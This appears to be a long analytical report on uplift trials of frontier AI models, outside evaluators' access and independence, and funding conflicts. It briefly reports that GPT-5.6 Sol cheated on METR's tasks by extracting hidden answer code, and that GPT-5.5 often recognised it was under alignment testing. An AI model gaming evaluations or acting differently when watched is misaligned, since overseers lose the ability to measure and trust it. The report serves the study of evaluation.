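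METR's list of its model evaluations, on its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, shows how much outsiders depend on developers. These evaluations test models working alone, so they are not uplift trials. METR marks 12 of the 15 reports as partnerships with developers. The other three, marked as having no company involvement, all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download.

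### The EU's call for "appropriate" access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models but does not spell out what that means. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a more precise way to describe access. They separated access to the model from information about it and from the time evaluators have, and defined three levels that they think match the Code's standards.

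| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read outputs, including from versions without safeguards | Minimal | Best practice |
| 2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities behind its words | Substantial | State of the art |
| 3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Comprehensive | More innovative |

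*Levels of access proposed by Charnock and colleagues. Each level includes the access granted at the one before it.*

The researchers matched the levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others could read it differently. They also note that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

An uplift trial usually needs only the first level of access, because participants type questions and read answers. Active Site could therefore have run its trial before a release without the deeper access that companies are most reluctant to give. The second level matters when attackers could retrain the model, as they can once a company publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Charnock and colleagues, nobody outside the developers had tried the third level on a closed model as of January 2026.

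Companies have reason to be careful with outside evaluators, who could leak trade secrets or use a safeguards-off model to do harm. Company staff also have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, logging what evaluators do and having them sign non-disclosure agreements. Uplift trials are harder to secure because the participants also use the model. Active Site gave safeguards-off models to 77 novices, whereas a typical outside evaluation involves a small team of professionals. OpenAI had its GPT-4 experts work at a guarded site, but that would be hard to keep up for eight weeks.

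Lack of time is the larger obstacle. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had allowed more than 20 days. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic later in 2026 included no use of the unreleased models.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory, days before a release

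Even the Code's 20 business days would cover only half of Active Site's laboratory work, which took eight weeks after a year or more of preparation. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Active Site published its results in February 2026, about six months after the participants had finished, too late to inform the release of any model in the trial.

Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run the trial, argues that this mismatch has become more serious because companies can no longer rely on the faster tests for reassurance. When models scored below human experts on biology benchmarks, a company could use those scores to help rule out danger within days. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score does not prove that a model would help a novice in the laboratory, but it means the company can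 no longer cite a low score as evidence that the model would not.

Righetti accepts that a large trial for every new model is unrealistic. He suggests a separate series of trials, perhaps one every six months, each testing several models. Companies would still run benchmarks on every model before release, and the trials would help them work out what a benchmark score means for real people. If decisions required constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models came out. Companies could pool money for these trials, or government AI institutes could run them.

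The proposal assumes that a company can reverse its decision. If a trial finds dangerous uplift three months after the release of a closed model, the company can tighten the filters for all its users. Righetti considers a few months of higher risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He excludes models that a company cannot recall, and cases where the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

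Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for dangerous tasks to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with it. Few outsiders have the computing resources to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the assessors' comments changed the final fine-tuning process, and the company published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. The review was serious, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and they did not measure what people could achieve with the model.

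Another difficulty with the proposal is that the relation between benchmark scores and human performance may change from one generation of models to the next. Active Site's participants gained little from models that did very well on written tests. A newer model might give beginners much clearer advice but score only slightly higher, because earlier models were already close to the maximum. A trial from six months earlier could then be misleading. Trials can also underestimate a model, as Righetti acknowledges, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and other companies may need months to build useful tools around it.

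He therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since biological filters can take months to build. So far, nobody appears to have kept to his six-month timetable for trials.

Developers have dealt with the time pressure by running shorter trials. Anthropic's 16-hour virus-protocol exercises fit easily between the end of training and a release. A company that waits until a model is nearly finished can test planning much more easily than laboratory skill.

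### What OpenAI's contracts allow

Outsiders who get early access usually have to sign a contract. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, who had agreed to keep confidential information secret. One excerpt lets assessors use their work in academic publications only if the use is not commercial, it reveals no confidential information without written permission, and they first submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing".

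Confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, everything those models produce, and any work assessors create with them. A model counts as non-public if it is not available to the general public on the proposed publication date. Results from testing an early model could therefore become less restricted after the model launches, but the excerpt contains no exception to the approval requirement for released models.

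This definition matters a great deal for misuse trials because it also covers unreleased versions of a model. A company would not normally release a version without safeguards to the public, so results from it would remain confidential even after the ordinary version went on sale. There is no sign that Active Site worked under these terms, which would have let OpenAI block any result obtained with its safeguards-off models.

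Another excerpt is less restrictive and apparently comes from a different agreement, since it uses different names for the parties. It lifts confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial results from generally available models. Two years is still a long time in this field. OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative", so it is unclear which assessors signed which terms. The first agreement also makes its own terms confidential, so assessors could not have told readers how much control OpenAI had over their reports. OpenAI revealed at least some of that control by publishing the excerpts.

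OpenAI says that non-disclosure agreements allow it to share information assessors need, and that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The reason for the agreements is convincing, since few companies would give outsiders a model with its safeguards off without restricting what they could reveal. But the review does not require a veto, because OpenAI could send corrections or publish a reply and leave the assessors to decide what to change.

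OpenAI has allowed several critical reports. It lists METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular as work published after its review. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also describes an awkward finding from Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5. The tests gave the model a reason to underperform, and it still answered correctly. But in 52% of samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew Apollo was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI therefore does not approve only flattering work, but outsiders cannot know whether it has rejected other reports.

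Developers have even more control over their own trials, which need no outside approval and have no fixed publication date. Anthropic, for example, publicly described its 2024 laboratory pilot in September 2025.

### METR's note on its own independence

METR (2026) describes the agreement under which it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, and access to the model's unfiltered written reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

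METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The cheating made its abilities very hard to measure. METR estimated that the model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

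OpenAI let METR publish this unwelcome result. METR wrote that they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the work for trade secrets and other confidential material, and would not judge METR's conclusions. METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It also warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

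Overall, however, METR did not think that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or had crossed the most serious threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. A report that the model was too dangerous to release would have been a much harder test of the informal understanding.

Lucas Sato, a METR employee, has described what METR removed from another report, apparently the one on GPT-5, after OpenAI reviewed it. The cuts included details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that the cuts did not affect the conclusions. Readers can see from his list what kinds of material METR removed, but they still have to rely on METR's judgment of its importance.

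Confidentiality also limits what METR's staff say in public. Under rules METR described in February 2026, they should comment on AI companies using only public information and, outside official communications, avoid sweeping statements about what no company can do. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something is considered a possible mistake, because it may reveal who has access. These rules help METR keep the trust of companies that share secrets with it, but they also prevent an employee who knows from confidential documents that a company's public claim is misleading from using that knowledge in an ordinary conversation or interview.

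METR does not accept money from AI companies, so payment cannot explain this restraint. But it does need access to their models, which a company can withdraw without giving a reason. METR still published its harsh review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

### Economists who left OpenAI

A company also controls what its employees publish. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. According to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four anonymous people familiar with the situation told Wired that the change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team.

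Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes his farewell message, in which he wrote of a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired's account of the message also came from its sources. His departure is a matter of public record, as is his new job at METR, which lists him among its technical staff.

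OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of the economic research team. The team's reporting line gives some support to the critics' concern. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, citing Wired, reports that chief economist Aaron Chatterji, who manages the work, answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a former political adviser to Bill Clinton. Lehane's job is to look after the company's public standing, so he has a reason to care how its research sounds. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

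Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, made an earlier complaint under his own name. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that the limits on publishing had "become too much". He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. His account is as consistent with caution as with dishonesty. Fortune (2024) reported at the time that OpenAI was disbanding his team and giving its economic research to Chatterji. It also noted that chief executive Sam Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

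The evidence that OpenAI discouraged unwelcome economic research is fairly strong, since Brundage complained about publishing limits before the anonymous accounts appeared. The evidence that it suppressed particular results is weaker, because Gizmodo gives data on the jobs that AI might replace as an example of what OpenAI was reluctant to publish but names no finished study. The dispute was not about an uplift trial, but productivity trials address closely related questions, and a team that expects trouble over a bad result may choose not to run the experiment.

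Developers don't all behave the same way. Anthropic published Shen and Tamkin's unwelcome finding about learning to code, but the company still decided for itself whether to publish it.

### Preregistration and its gaps

Preregistration would make it harder for a company to hide a finished trial, because outsiders could ask for the result once the planned end date had passed. Active Site registered its trial, and Shen and Tamkin registered theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI do not report having registered their biological trials.

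The need for secrecy only partly excuses a company from registering a trial. A registration can give the sample size, main outcome and method of analysis without describing a dangerous task, and a code name can hide the identity of an unreleased model. METR uses animal code names, such as "playful-panda", when it discusses non-public models. A company could give the sensitive details to a government institute and publish them later or not at all.

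A trial registry covers only the trials that companies choose to enter. It can show that a result is missing but not what the result was, and a company can say that it abandoned the trial for practical reasons. Registration also does not help when it comes after the experiments, as it did in Cui and colleagues' study of Copilot.

### What a reporting standard can enforce

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, deals with what companies leave out of the results they publish. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers to report the exact model version, the safeguards in place during testing, the number of test items and the uncertainty in the scores. The template also covers how long the company had to interpret the results before release, and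 whether anyone involved disagreed about what the results meant.

Answers to some of these questions would have filled gaps in Anthropic's account of its Opus 4 planning trial. McCaslin and colleagues call the trial valuable but say its worth may be limited if outsiders cannot examine the method. For details that would help an attacker, they recommend that a company show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement in its own report. Such a review would answer much of the argument that safety requires secrecy.

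The standard mainly covers benchmarks, and its guidance for human uplift studies is only preliminary. It also assesses the quality of the report, so a company could score well by perfectly describing a badly designed trial. The checklist has no item on who had the right to block or edit the findings. OpenAI's list of details it wants outside evaluators to report, subject to confidentiality, also omits this, though it includes the tools a model could use and any cheating. Readers would learn more if every outside report began with a note like METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol.

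A reporting standard cannot reveal a trial that a company never mentions. Companies also choose whether to adopt this one, unless a law or contract requires it.

### Agreeing on publication in advance

A contract could replace the developer's veto with a narrow right to redact, agreed before anyone sees a result. The developer might have 30 days to use that right, after which the evaluator could publish everything else. METR and OpenAI already had a similar informal understanding, so writing it down would add little constraint on OpenAI if it intended to honour it.

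Evaluators have little power to demand such terms, because a company can choose a more compliant evaluator or none at all. Common rules would help, since evaluators could point to a standard instead of negotiating alone. Charnock and colleagues describe one attempt, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough access to assess the system. Governments have also taken an interest through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of AI, but it does not oblige any company to sign a better contract.

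Disputes could still arise under a good contract. A developer could claim that a damaging conclusion depends on a trade secret, and the evaluator might not be able to explain publicly why it disagrees. An independent arbitrator with permission to see the full report could settle the dispute, but probably not before the model's release. The developer could also comply with the contract and still refuse the evaluator access to its next model.

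## Money and personal ties, and whether results follow them

A developer that can withhold its next model has leverage even over evaluators it doesn't pay. Many evaluators also take company money, and the best evidence on whether such payments affect results comes from medicine. Drug and device makers have funded trials of their own products for decades, so researchers can compare thousands of those trials with trials that had other funders.

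### What sponsorship did to drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. It was published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 in 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 in 100 company-sponsored studies would do so. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

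Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-sponsored and other trials on standard quality checks, including how researchers randomised patients, whether they concealed the assignments, how many patients they lost track of and whether they reported outcomes selectively. Company-sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely to have satisfactory blinding. A reader who judged each trial by a checklist would therefore have missed the bias, and a reporting standard for AI trials could miss it too.

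Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, argues that company-funded trials tend to favour the company's product because companies control the research. They choose the comparison treatment, the dose, the patients, the length of the trial and the measure of success, and they can make each choice in their own favour without breaking any rule of good practice. They also publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Part of the pattern may have a more innocent cause, since companies tend to pay for large trials of products they already expect to work.

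Uplift trials involve similar choices. The control arm's resources correspond to the comparison treatment in a drug trial, and a written plan or a count of pull requests stands in for the outcome people care about, as a blood test may stand in for survival. Developers also hire contractors, as drug companies do. Sismondo reports that 70% to 75% of the drug industry's spending on clinical trials goes to contract research organisations. OpenAI hired Gryphon Scientific and Anthropic hired Deloitte, but both developers put their own names on the results. The field study of Copilot is closer to the arrangement that worries Sismondo, because the companies ran the experiments and academics were prominent among the authors.

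Bias can enter the conclusions even when the numbers are sound. Lundh and colleagues found that results and conclusions agreed less often in company-sponsored studies (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The industry-sponsored studies found smaller benefits, yet 18 of 19 drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial is somewhat similar, because the company put its reassuring interpretation in the summary and the significant total in a footnote.

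Openness about methods may not be enough to stop results from favouring sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Results favoured the sponsor about as often in trials with a public analysis plan (89%) as in trials without one (88%). However, these were heavily cited trials, and journals and readers may pay more attention to positive findings.

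The medical evidence applies most directly to productivity trials, where the seller of a coding assistant wants a large effect, just as a drugmaker does. It applies less directly to misuse trials, because a developer can gain from either a small or a large measured effect.

### Evaluators who take company money, and one that refuses it

METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers, although it used to be open to these within limits. The stricter rule is likely to matter more over time. Some Anthropic employees have pledged large parts of their shares to charity, so a growing amount of philanthropic money will depend on that company's success.

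AI companies give METR "significant free tokens", the units of text by which they charge for using a model. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company stopped providing them, METR would have to pay to use that company's models, though it would still have its donors' funding.

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite position. It asks the companies it assesses to pay a fair market price because it thinks evaluation should grow into a functioning industry like other established ones. It considers this the best arrangement until other mechanisms become practical. Apollo refuses work if payment depends on the outcome, and it refuses grants or investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

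OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline it. The company says that payment never depends on the results.

Such a rule prevents a company from buying a particular finding, but the company still decides whom to hire next time. An assessor who has published two harsh reports may reasonably wonder whether the company will offer a third contract. METR avoids this pressure by refusing fees. A common fund could reduce it if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum's grants partly do this, since no single company awards them, but the industry still pays for them.

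Epoch AI, whose researchers Ho and Berg criticised the developers' biological tests, is funded by donations and by work for other organisations. Its *Funders* page lists paid or contractual work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, and a benchmark built for METR. When choosing partners, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence and whether the work will be public. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors do not subsidise companies.

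Epoch now promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements, a lesson it learned from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had paid for and could largely see. In January 2025 Epoch conceded that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about. Epoch also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. It therefore has a modest financial interest in the industry it studies, which it has disclosed.

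Epoch's dependence on one donor is a bigger concern for its independence than its work for companies. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $47.8 million is about 96% of all donations for which Epoch publishes an amount. Epoch could lose a company contract with only some inconvenience, but it would probably have to cut most of its staff if it lost Coefficient Giving's funding.

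### Where Coefficient Giving's money went

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, regards advanced AI and engineered pandemics as possible causes of global catastrophe. It funds many of the organisations that test for those dangers. None of the main uplift trials lists it as a direct funder, but it has given general grants to the organisations that ran them.

RAND and SecureBio are both such grantees, though it is unclear whether the gifts helped to pay for RAND's red-team study. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a grant of $4 million over three years from November 2024, a period that includes SecureBio's 2025 trial with Scale AI. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* list also includes an earlier grant for SecureBio's work on early warning of pathogens. SecureBio can spend general support as it likes, so some of the $4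 million may have paid staff who worked on the trial, but Zhang and colleagues do not name a funder.

SecureBio has received money both from a philanthropist worried about AI and from companies that build it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test through its work with the AI Safety Fund. That test was one of the eight benchmarks in the trial with Scale AI.

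Sentinel Bio, one of the Active Site trial's three funders, is a similar philanthropy. The Hertz Foundation's *Claire Qureshi, MBA* describes it as a fund for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, with a near-term focus on risks where new technology meets biology. Qureshi, Sentinel Bio's chief executive, and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, sat on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues do not list Coefficient Giving among the trial's funders.

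The paper leaves open how much power this board had, but the Forum wrote in its announcement that the board's review would dictate whether and when the results were released. It called the board independent, although the funders held two seats. The two funders' interests probably differed, because a null result is more welcome to AI companies than to a fund that exists to prevent AI-assisted pandemics. This makes it less likely that either funder could have quietly suppressed an unwelcome finding, though it does not replace a guaranteed right to publish.

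METR's list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and many others, but not Coefficient Giving. METR acknowledges that the list is incomplete. Its confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels from public to tightly restricted, also covers funding (METR, 2026). Coefficient Giving's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence about where METR's money comes from.

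METR has other ties to these organisations. Ajeya Cotra, a member of its technical staff, previously made AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. The Audacious Project funded a joint project between METR and RAND. Luca Righetti's post for METR (2026) describes his part in the Active Site trial, so METR was involved in both the best-known productivity trial and the largest laboratory trial. A mistaken assumption shared by these colleagues could affect several studies, even if each organisation had a different donor.

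### Links between the funder and Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also has ties to Anthropic, one of the developers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the grants, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. In a conflict-of-interest summary published under its former name, the funder acknowledges that many of its staff have "close personal ties" to organisations that benefit from its grants.

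Other donors have similar links. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round. He has given $600,000 to Epoch AI, and he is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought money to Epoch and METR. METR refuses company money, but it can still receive money from people who invested in a company.

It is unclear which result these ties would favour. Investors in Anthropic might want its models to look useful and safe. People who fear AI might want the same models to look dangerous, and Anthropic itself often argues that they could become dangerous. The published results are also mixed. METR reported a slowdown among programmers who mostly used Claude, and it criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, while Epoch's Ho and Berg largely supported Anthropic's stronger safeguards.

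### Do worried funders buy alarming findings?

Critics have argued since 2023 that philanthropic money pushes research towards alarming conclusions. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made the most detailed case in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), which traced the biological evidence behind a policy paper that favoured limits on releasing model weights. Much of that evidence led back to statements by Anthropic that outsiders could not check, or to an experiment that gave people a chatbot but had no control group. 1a3orn also pointed to Open Philanthropy's funding of this work. Readers could mistake a long list of citations for many independent findings, when a few connected organisations were citing one another.

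In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through another nonprofit, for AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies. In December it reported that RAND had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Critics feared that such influence would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that rules written for distant catastrophes would benefit the largest companies.

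This criticism undermines an assumption in the medical research. Sismondo infers that company money causes the bias partly because there is "no reason to think" that other funding pushes results in any consistent direction. There is such a reason with AI, because the largest alternative to company money comes from people who already believe the technology may be catastrophic. Comparing company-funded and philanthropically funded trials would therefore show how results differ between two interested parties, with no neutral baseline.

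The best reply to the concern about funding is that these organisations have published results that do not help their funders' cause. RAND reported no meaningful uplift in January 2024, a month after Politico's article about its funding. Sentinel Bio helped pay for Active Site's trial, which had a null result, and Sentinel Bio's chief executive was among those who authorised publication. 1a3orn's complaint about missing control groups no longer applies to most of the main trials. A funder who wanted alarming numbers could have paid far less for another exercise without controls.

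A second defence is that the funders mostly choose people who already share their worries, so they have no need to bend anyone's findings. This is probably true, but it answers only part of the criticism. Choosing the researchers also means choosing the questions, and philanthropists have paid far more for studies of whether AI could help to make a virus than for studies of whether it helps laboratories to stop one. The overall picture can therefore be lopsided even if every trial is reported honestly. The choice of researchers can also affect how results are interpreted. A sceptic will notice that RAND soon moved away from the conclusion of its reassuring study, although the models had improved a great deal by then.

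### The trials side by side

The table below includes the main trials that had a control arm without AI. In misuse trials run by developers, low uplift counts as favorable to the company and high uplift as mixed. The Los Alamos row refers to the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which came from a US government laboratory that does not sell chatbots.

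| Trial | Who paid | Who ran it | Model | Outcome measured | Result | Did it suit the sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 planning, 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI, with Gryphon | GPT-4 | Scores for written answers | Small gains, not significant after correction | Yes, as presented |
| Red-team study, 2024 | RAND's donors and income | RAND, with Gryphon | Two unnamed chatbots | Viability of attack plans | No significant difference | Unclear |
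| Anthropic laboratory pilot, 2024 | Anthropic | Anthropic | A version of Claude | Basic laboratory work | No sign of uplift | Yes |
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | Government laboratory | Los Alamos | One AI system | Laboratory procedure | No significant difference | No clear preference |
| Weapon acquisition plan, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Deloitte | Claude Opus 4 | Plan score | 63% against 25% | Mixed |
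| Virus protocol, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Protocol score | 1.97 times the control score | Mixed |
| Virus protocol, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Protocol score | 64% against 37% | Mixed |
| Novices in the laboratory, 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard | Active Site | Leading models from three developers | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% finished | Industry yes, Sentinel Bio less so |
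| Novices on written problems, 2025 | No funder named | Scale AI and SecureBio | Several leading models | Correct answers | About 17% against 5% | Yes |
| Web server task, 2022 | GitHub and Microsoft | GitHub and Microsoft | Copilot | Time to finish | 55.8% less time | Yes |
| Logging task, 2024 | Google | Google | Internal tools | Time to finish | About 21% less time, uncertain | Yes |
| Copilot at three companies, 2022–23 | The companies | The companies, with academic analysts | Copilot | Pull requests | 26% more | Yes, for Microsoft |
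| *Dear Diary*, 2024 | Microsoft | Mostly Microsoft staff | Copilot | Attitudes and pull requests | No significant change in pull requests | No |
| Learning to code, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | GPT-4o | Quiz score | 50% against 67% | No |
| Open-source tasks, early 2025 | METR's donors | METR | Mostly Claude, in Cursor | Time to finish | 19% more time | Not obviously |
| Open-source tasks, late 2025 | METR's donors | METR | Newer AI tools | Time to finish | 4% to 18% less time, unreliable | No |

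*Main uplift trials with a control arm that worked without AI. Years are those of the experiment where known, otherwise of publication.*

The productivity trials come closest to the medical pattern. All three that reported a clear benefit came from companies that sell or build the tools, and METR's first trial found a slowdown. But two of the five company-run trials also had disappointing results. If sponsorship made no difference and the three benefits were spread at random among the seven trials, all three would be in company-run trials about 29% of the time. The trials also differed so much in participants and tasks that the same gap could have appeared if the sponsors had been swapped.

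The nine biology results vary more with the participants' task and the quality of the models than with who funded the trial. None of the three laboratory trials found a significant benefit on its main measure, whether the money came from a developer, a government laboratory or a mixture of industry and philanthropy. Among the written and planning trials, the two that used models from 2023 found no significant difference after correction, and the four that used models from 2025 or 2026 found large gains. Anthropic reported both a null result in the laboratory and large gains in written or planning work, and the gains in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial also came from written work.

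That does not show that sponsors had no influence. If the effect were as large as the one in medicine, with 50% of independent trials and 64% of company trials favouring the product, a researcher would need roughly 200 comparable trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The table has 16 trials, which differ in the people, task, model and safeguards as well as the sponsor. It also includes only published trials, and a company's most effective influence may be over the unpublished ones.

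A cleaner test would need far fewer trials. A developer and an outside body could each run the same registered protocol on the same model, with separate participants and graders, and publish the results whatever they were. If the results differed by more than chance would explain, the task and the model would be unlikely causes. The closest existing pair is the Active Site trial and the one by Scale AI and SecureBio. They shared many models but used different outcome measures, and no developer ran either trial.

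## Which studies governments and sceptics relied on

Governments had to make policy using the existing trials and a few they ran themselves, without waiting for a developer and an outside body to run matching ones. Sceptics used the same small set of studies to dispute both the danger and the usefulness of AI models.

### The Commerce Department's use of the RAND study

In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, wrote a report on whether to restrict AI models whose weights anyone can download. Its chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, *Public Safety*, cites RAND's red-team study in five footnotes and OpenAI's GPT-4 trial in none.

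NTIA wrote that no current model offered uplift beyond what the internet provides on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It cited no trial for this, and the sentence's only footnote gives a possible exception, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold. NTIA used the RAND study for other points, such as the expertise and equipment needed to turn a design into a weapon. Elsewhere in the chapter, it wrote that the comparison between open models and sources such as search engines "remains unclear", which is closer to what RAND's study of 12 teams could show.

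OpenAI's trial was more relevant to NTIA's question because only OpenAI had tested a version without safeguards. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and NTIA noted that doing so for one of Meta's models cost less than $200. NTIA did not explain why it left the OpenAI trial out. It may have distrusted a company's study of its own product, or preferred RAND's firmer reassurance.

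The policy in NTIA's *Open Model Weights Report* was more cautious than the sentence about uplift. NTIA supported letting developers release weights for now, recommended that the government monitor new models, and left open the option of restricting releases later. It acknowledged that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future releases.

### A company's trial in an international report

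The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which the UK government published that February with guidance from over 100 experts, gave company evidence much more weight. Its discussion of biological uplift begins with Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4, which it describes as a "real-world uplift study" that found "substantial assistance". It then mentions earlier RAND and OpenAI trials that found little or no effect, and warns that they had small samples and potentially unrepresentative participants, and quickly became outdated.

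The last point is fair, but the warning about sample size applies at least as much to Anthropic's trial, whose groups were less than half the size of OpenAI's. Anthropic's participants also wrote plans and did no laboratory work, so "real-world" somewhat overstates the trial's realism. Bengio and colleagues did say in their summary of the past year's changes that larger studies were needed to confirm the new results, but they did not mention there that the measured uplift was just inside the acceptable range under Anthropic's own threshold.

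Bengio and colleagues marked industry sources with an asterisk, so readers can see that the OpenAI and Anthropic trials came from companies and the RAND study did not. The asterisk applies to work published by a for-profit AI company, or with more than half of its authors from such companies. It does not show who funded the work, so a study that AI companies fund through a nonprofit can appear without one. For example, their report's reference to the Frontier Model Forum has no asterisk, although AI developers fund the Forum.

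Developers' results also entered the report indirectly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Their chart of models' scores on weapons-related tests relied entirely on documents from the same three companies. A company's precaution is evidence that its staff were uncertain, but it does not separately measure uplift. A reader who counts both the Opus 4 trial and the stronger safeguards that followed it as evidence of danger is partly counting the same trial twice.

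On productivity, Bengio and colleagues drew on reviews covering many kinds of work. They reported typical gains of 20% to 60% in controlled studies and 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments, with outliers at both ends. The 19% slowdown that METR found among open-source programmers would be one of the low outliers. This fits METR's warning that its result applied to a particular group of people and to early-2025 tools.

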